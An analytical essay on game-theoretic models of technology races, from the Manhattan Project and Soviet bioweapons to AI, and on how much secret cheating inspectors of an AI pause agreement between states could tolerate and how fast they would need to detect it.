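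Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far South Africa's nuclear programme had got. However, in 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both superpowers pressed South Africa not to use it. South Africa also had no neighbour with a weapons programme to race against. Secrecy may have saved it from punishment, but the case is weak evidence of how two close rivals behave when they cannot see each other's progress.

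In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb needed ran from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 percent of the American economy. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that as decisiveness rose, spending on safety fell relative to spending on speed.

They give no figure for spending on safety, and it can't be inferred from the growth of the whole project. They also treat physicists' continued publication of their results as a sign that nobody was yet giving up safety for speed. Open publication may show that scientists did not feel they were in a race, but it also helped anyone else who wanted a bomb.

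Fear of Germany clearly drove the bomb project at first. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. The article cites this as evidence but wrongly says he wrote it to President Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when it no longer had a rival in the race for an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project continued at full speed and tested its first bomb that July. The war with Japan was one reason, and there may have been others.

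### Leaders that did not know they were ahead

In the missile race and the Manhattan Project, the United States was ahead and did not know it. That fits the founding model, in which a leader becomes more careful only when it can see its lead. But both times the United States kept going after it learned that it was ahead, contrary to the model. By then it had built factories and organisations for the purpose and had further uses for the weapons, a kind of momentum that static models leave out.

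A third case, which comes closer to measuring safety, is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The usual count is at least 66 deaths, though Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982 and give more than 100. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, workers had failed to replace an air filter.

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet scientists did not believe this and said that fear of an American advance made them favour speed. The Soviet Union therefore had a large lead that it did not know about, and its programme had an accident that killed people. This is probably the best historical illustration of why information matters in these models, although similar carelessness also happens in laboratories that are not racing anyone.

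Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a model they had already built, with only one example for each combination of capability gap and information. Someone with a different model could probably illustrate the same four combinations with other races, or assign South Africa to a different one. A proper test would begin with a list of technology races compiled without regard to their outcomes. Researchers would then record what each side believed about the gap at the time, and look for accident records, safety budgets or skipped tests.

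The evidence from 2026 has a similar problem, because the companies chose which events to make public. A developer has good reason to announce that it delayed a model and to keep quiet about shortening its safety tests to keep up with a rival.

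## What the models imply for verifying an agreement between states

An agreement to limit AI could survive some cheating. The usual test in arms control is whether a state would discover a significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the US Senate a version of this test in 1988, when it was considering the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said the response had to come soon enough to deny the violator any benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that a year later, an American government assessment for START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

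Race models are most useful for the second task, because the size of the lead helps determine how much cheating is significant. But in most of them nobody looks for violations, pays for monitoring or misreads the evidence, so any conclusion about how much cheating a state could tolerate must be inferred. *Agreements Have a Clock* is the main exception.

### How much secret progress a leader could ignore

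In the founding model with public information, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider hidden progress, but their formula can be extended to it. Suppose the leader knows the gap at the time of the agreement, and its rival may since have gained up to v in secret. The true gap could then be as small as Δ − v. A leader that wants to be sure of staying ahead has to act as if it were, so its safety level is

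s = (Δ − v)/e

again with a maximum of 1. The leader can ignore any gain up to Δ − e, because the remaining lead is still large enough for full care. Beyond that point, each further unit of undetected gain lowers its safety level by 1/e.

| Lead (Δ) and enmity (e) | Gain the leader can ignore | Safety level if v = 0.2 | Safety level if v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δ = 0.8, e = 0.5** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
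| **Δ = 0.6, e = 0.5** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Δ = 0.4, e = 0.5** | None | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Δ = 0.8, e = 0.8** | None | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A larger lead or lower enmity therefore makes more cheating tolerable. Turning the margin into a deadline for inspectors also requires knowing how fast a secret programme could advance. If the programme gained 0.05 a month, a margin of 0.3 would last six months. If the leader needed two of those months to respond, inspectors would have four months to detect the programme.

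The margin depends on the rival avoiding risks that are against its own interest. A laggard that dropped all precautions anyway would win whenever the leader's safety level was above Δ − v. Against such a rival, the leader in the first row of the table would have to cut its safety to 0.6 at v = 0.2, and no gain would be small enough to ignore.

However, a leader may not need to protect itself against every possible gain. In the first row with v = 0.4, suppose the rival can see the leader's safety level before choosing its own. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins whether or not the rival has cheated, and its expected payoff is 0.8. If the leader keeps full care, it gets 1 against an honest rival, but a rival that has cheated will overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, leaving the leader with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Full care is therefore better if the leader puts the chance of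 cheating below about 29 percent.

Full care is also safer for everyone in this case. If the chance of cheating is 20 percent, the overall risk of disaster is 8 percent when the leader maintains full care and 20 percent when it cuts safety as a precaution. Inspectors could therefore help just by making cheating look unlikely, even if they could never rule it out.

### How late a discovery can come

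Fudenberg and Koh come closer to a theory of detection in an extension of their pacing model. Two firms start level, and each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys the result. Both have agreed to pace, and each will race forever once it sees the other cheat. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and keeps it afterwards. The agreement holds if racing in secret is worth no more to a firm than continuing to pace.

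With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, as before, pacing is worth 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4L)

which reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6 it is worth

0.4762 − 0.0916 × exp(−2.1L)

which reaches 0.4 when L is only about 0.09. If firms discount the future at 50 percent a year, these limits are about three years and eight months at a hazard of 15 percent a year, and about six months at 10 percent a year. The agreement tolerates slower detection when the technology is more dangerous because the cheat has to live with the danger too. Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at 1 or above it can survive any lag.

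Because the rivals start level, the result does not show how a lead changes the tolerable lag in detecting cheating. Fudenberg and Koh don't examine this, but their payoffs allow a rough answer. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold, both sides have agreed to pace, which preserves the gap, and discovery of cheating again leads to a permanent race. The leader is no more tempted to cheat than a level rival would be, because its profits grow at the same rates whatever the gap. The laggard is more tempted than a level rival, because its progress adds no danger while it remains behind, and the leader starts racing only when it discovers the cheating.

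| Hazard | Longest lag if the rivals are level | Longest lag if one is clearly behind |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 0.13 |

At a hazard of 0.9, a laggard is "clearly behind" when the gap exceeds about 0.06. The limit is the same for every gap above that, at about a fifth of the limit for level rivals. An agreement has to find a laggard's cheating sooner because the laggard profits from every gain, even one that leaves it behind. The founding model implied the opposite, that a leader with a large lead could overlook secret gains because they did not threaten its victory.

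Inspectors may also have to confirm that a state has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. With the same values for α, β and r and a constant hazard of 2.5, the paper's formulas give a threshold of a quarter of a time unit.

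Faster detection does not always help in that model, because a firm then loses less by waiting and may want proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. When the firms only partly trust each other, speeding up detection can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, then restore it once detection is fast enough. An inspectorate that could reliably confirm a halt only after several months might therefore encourage each state to wait for the other to stop first. A common stopping date would avoid some of this problem, though each state would still have to trust the other to keep to it.

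### A race with inspectors in it

Researchers have modelled inspection for decades, usually without including a race. Donald Wittman's 1989 article *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* treats verification as a game in which a state cannot be certain of detecting a violation. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* reviews other inspection models, which study how to guarantee detection, how soon it comes and whether it deters. The paper adds a price for monitoring and a response window that shrinks over time.

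In Gan's model, a leader and a laggard both pause capability research but continue safety research. Inspectors find a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and each state pays 27m for their work. If they find the programme in time, the other state restarts its own and the two return to an ordinary race. If they don't, the cheat gets away with it. The payoffs before the cost of monitoring are the same for both states:

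| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **It cheats and the rival does not respond in time** | 3.2 |
| **Both comply** | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 1.0 |
| **It waits while the rival advances** | 0.6 |

A state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. It therefore complies if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. In the main example, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so inspectors must be able to detect cheating at an average rate of 0.032 times a month. Inspection at that level lowers each state's payoff by about 0.86, well under the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

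This is enough to make cheating unattractive, but it would hardly satisfy Nitze's test, because a state that cheated would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent would lower each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. The largest reduction either state would accept gives a detection chance of about 49 percent. A government that insisted on near-certain detection would therefore have to refuse an agreement that neither state would break if both followed their interests.

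The cost also rises during the pause. Although the capability gap stays the same, both states' stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme that begins later can catch up faster:

| Months since the pause began | Time the laggard needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| **6** | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
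| **24** | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that cooperation is worth, so the states no longer have a reason to pay for it. If the leader took two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the price would prevent it from starting. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, during which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

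A fixed deadline for detecting violations can therefore become useless. A one-year deadline would be just about good enough on the agreement's first day. But a laggard that started cheating a year later could overtake the leader in 8.6 months, so discovering the violation in the tenth month would meet the deadline but be too late to prevent the overtaking.

In this model, a lead helps an agreement start, although its length in months can be misleading. The laggard is only six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas spread as the gap closes. A laggard that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need the leader's ideas would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, an agreement with such a rival could start only if the lead were at least 11.6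 months. The minimum lead would fall to 7.3 months if the rival had half the leader's computing power, and to 4.9 months if it had a quarter.

When two rivals are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement can still work if a small lead is of little use. If a cheater needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, cooperation could not begin.

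All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main scenario, a laggard that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still finishes first. If only the finish mattered, this cheating would not be worth a response.

The model also leaves out false alarms, because every finding of cheating in it is correct. Suppose that a rival has a 5 percent chance of cheating, and that inspectors catch 80 percent of cheats but wrongly report 10 percent of honest states. Only about 30 percent of their reports of cheating would be correct. A leader that restarted development after every report would usually end an agreement that its rival had kept.

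### Whether anyone would respond

The prospect of detection deters violations only if a response is likely to follow. A paper sceptical of arms control from the National Institute for Public Policy (August 2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it can go on honouring a treaty long after its opponents have stopped.

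In Gan's game, a state responds to a rival's advance by racing because it does better in a race (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). That preference can reverse if a race is dangerous enough. In Gan's simulated scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of disaster. When *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader would rather let the laggard advance than join it in a race. The laggard can foresee this, so the leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. By month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement works for about four months.

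A threat to respond to a violation with trade penalties or a halt to chip supplies might be more believable than a threat to race, because these measures are less drastic. The leader could also prepare them before any violation. None of the models described here includes these options, so they are probably too pessimistic about agreements between states that still trade with each other.

### Checking compliance without revealing capability

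A state that lets inspectors in may reveal more than whether it is complying with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance without threatening the inspected state's security. If no arrangement does both, the two sides keep arming even though both would gain from a deal. The main results still hold in a version of the model, given in an online appendix, where both sides can arm.

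The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, notes that information gathered for monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or targets. Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, under which the superpowers would have photographed each other's territory from the air, is an example. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it promised the United States an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. A state that is behind in AI could have the same objection to inspections, which might reveal that it was further behind than its rival thought, or where its data centres were.

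Race models add a different reason for caution, because rivals that learn they are close in capability may take less care, as they do in the founding model. It therefore makes sense to distinguish information about compliance, such as whether a state has a training run above an agreed size, from information about capability, such as how its best model performs on tests. Gan makes a similar distinction for companies, whose use of computing power for safety can be monitored without publishing any finding that would help a rival.

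Inspectors who only count chips cannot tell whether a state is using them for customers or for capability research. To find out, they would have to look at what is running on the chips, which might show them how advanced the work is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

A leader also needs some information about capability, because the amount of cheating it could ignore, worked out above, depends on Δ. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange both kinds of information, including the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. According to the paper, this would build trust for a later verification regime and help each side judge whether the other is close to a catastrophically dangerous system. The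 exchange could be worthwhile if it showed a wide gap or a shared danger. If it showed that the two states were almost level, the race models suggest that they should have their limits in place before the exchange.

An independent inspectorate might reduce the conflict by examining capabilities in private and telling each government only whether the other had broken the agreement. It could also report whether the gap was still above a certain size, without giving the figure. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors with their most valuable secrets, and a report that the gap had fallen below that size would be the kind of news that makes a race more dangerous.

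### Do the assumptions fit states?

The margin of Δ − e comes from a model of teams that race once for a single prize. Its assumptions fit states to different degrees:

| Assumption | How well it fits states | Effect on tolerable cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **A known gap** | Poorly, because states can hide their best systems | The leader has to subtract its possible error from the margin |
| **One prize** | Partly, because smaller advances also bring military and commercial benefits | Small secret gains may matter even when the leader stays ahead |
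| **A single decision-maker** | Poorly, because companies build the systems and governments change | A state may cheat without a decision to do so, or fail to respond |
| **A shared disaster** | Well for a global loss of control, less well for accidents that stay in one country | Fear of disaster may not restrain a laggard |
| **Safety that costs speed** | Partly, because safety research can continue while capability research stops | The leader may not have to cut safety as soon as its lead shrinks |
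| **One-time choices** | Poorly, because states can inspect, respond and renegotiate | The speed of detection and response matters as well as the size of the gain |

Uncertainty about the gap can reduce the margin sharply. In the example with Δ = 0.8 and e = 0.5, the leader could ignore a gain of 0.3. If its estimate of Δ might be 0.2 too high, it can safely ignore only 0.1. Better intelligence about the starting gap would then help the leader as much as faster detection of cheating.

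The models' least realistic assumption is that each state is a single decision-maker. A company might break an agreement without its government's knowledge, and inspectors would then need to establish who was responsible. Gan's model leaves out the interaction between governments and their own AI companies. Domestic politics can also favour an agreement. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that comes with a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. A race model with fixed payoffs cannot represent this effect.

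Governments may also fear defeat more than disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk while misaligned AI is a future one. On that view, the leader loses security whenever its rival gains capability, so even the smallest violation matters. The formula is extreme in leaving disaster out of a state's calculations altogether, but a government that gave disaster some weight could still find the founding model's margin too generous.

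Either state can cause a disaster on its own, even if both fear the same one. In Gan's simulations of a 24-month pause that both states respect, the chance of disaster is 7 percent if the first state to finish can end the danger from both. It is 79 percent if each state's AI remains dangerous until that state finishes, partly because the laggard learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Verifying only which state is ahead would miss most of this risk.

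Requiring both states to do the same safety research, and verifying that too, would help. In Gan's example, matched safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months because it makes cooperation more valuable, so the states have more to lose if the agreement ends. It doesn't slow a cheating state's progress.

### When a long lead makes an agreement harder

A state with a long lead may refuse limits. In one of the models described earlier, the leading state prefers to race, and in another it is too far ahead to need a pact. But in both, an agreement would require it to give up either its lead or its secrets. An agreement that froze the gap would be more attractive. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that American leaders have favoured arms control when they thought it would preserve an American advantage. If so, the laggard would be harder to persuade, because it would have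 to accept inspections under an agreement that kept it in second place.

In Gan's model, the laggard is more tempted to break an agreement when the leader has better prospects in a race. In the main example, each state expects half the control over AI's future if the agreement breaks down into a race, and the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the leader expects 55 percent, the laggard gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months. At 60 percent, it lasts 2.9 months. These figures hold the laggard's catch-up time fixed, so they leave out the extra time a larger lead would give inspectors.

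*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats verification as a separate problem, but its payoffs can show how likely detection would have to be. Suppose that a disaster costs each state 2 (C = 2), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. Both states have agreed to pause, and if inspectors catch the laggard racing in time, the leader races too:

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of timely detection that deters the laggard |
|---|---|
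| **0.05** | 6% |
| **0.10** | 18% |
| **0.15** | 22% |
| **Above about 0.17** | The leader would not carry out its threat |

This calculation follows from Roussel and colleagues' model, although they do not make it. As the lead grows, the laggard has less chance of winning under a pause and so needs a stronger deterrent. Once the lead exceeds about 0.17, better inspectors would make no difference, because the laggard already knows that the leader will not respond by racing.

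A different penalty could solve this, and it might not have to be large. At a lead of 0.3, a laggard that cheats raises its chance of winning from about 5 to 18 percent, but the risk of disaster offsets much of that benefit. If inspectors caught cheating half the time, a penalty worth about a tenth of the prize would deter it.
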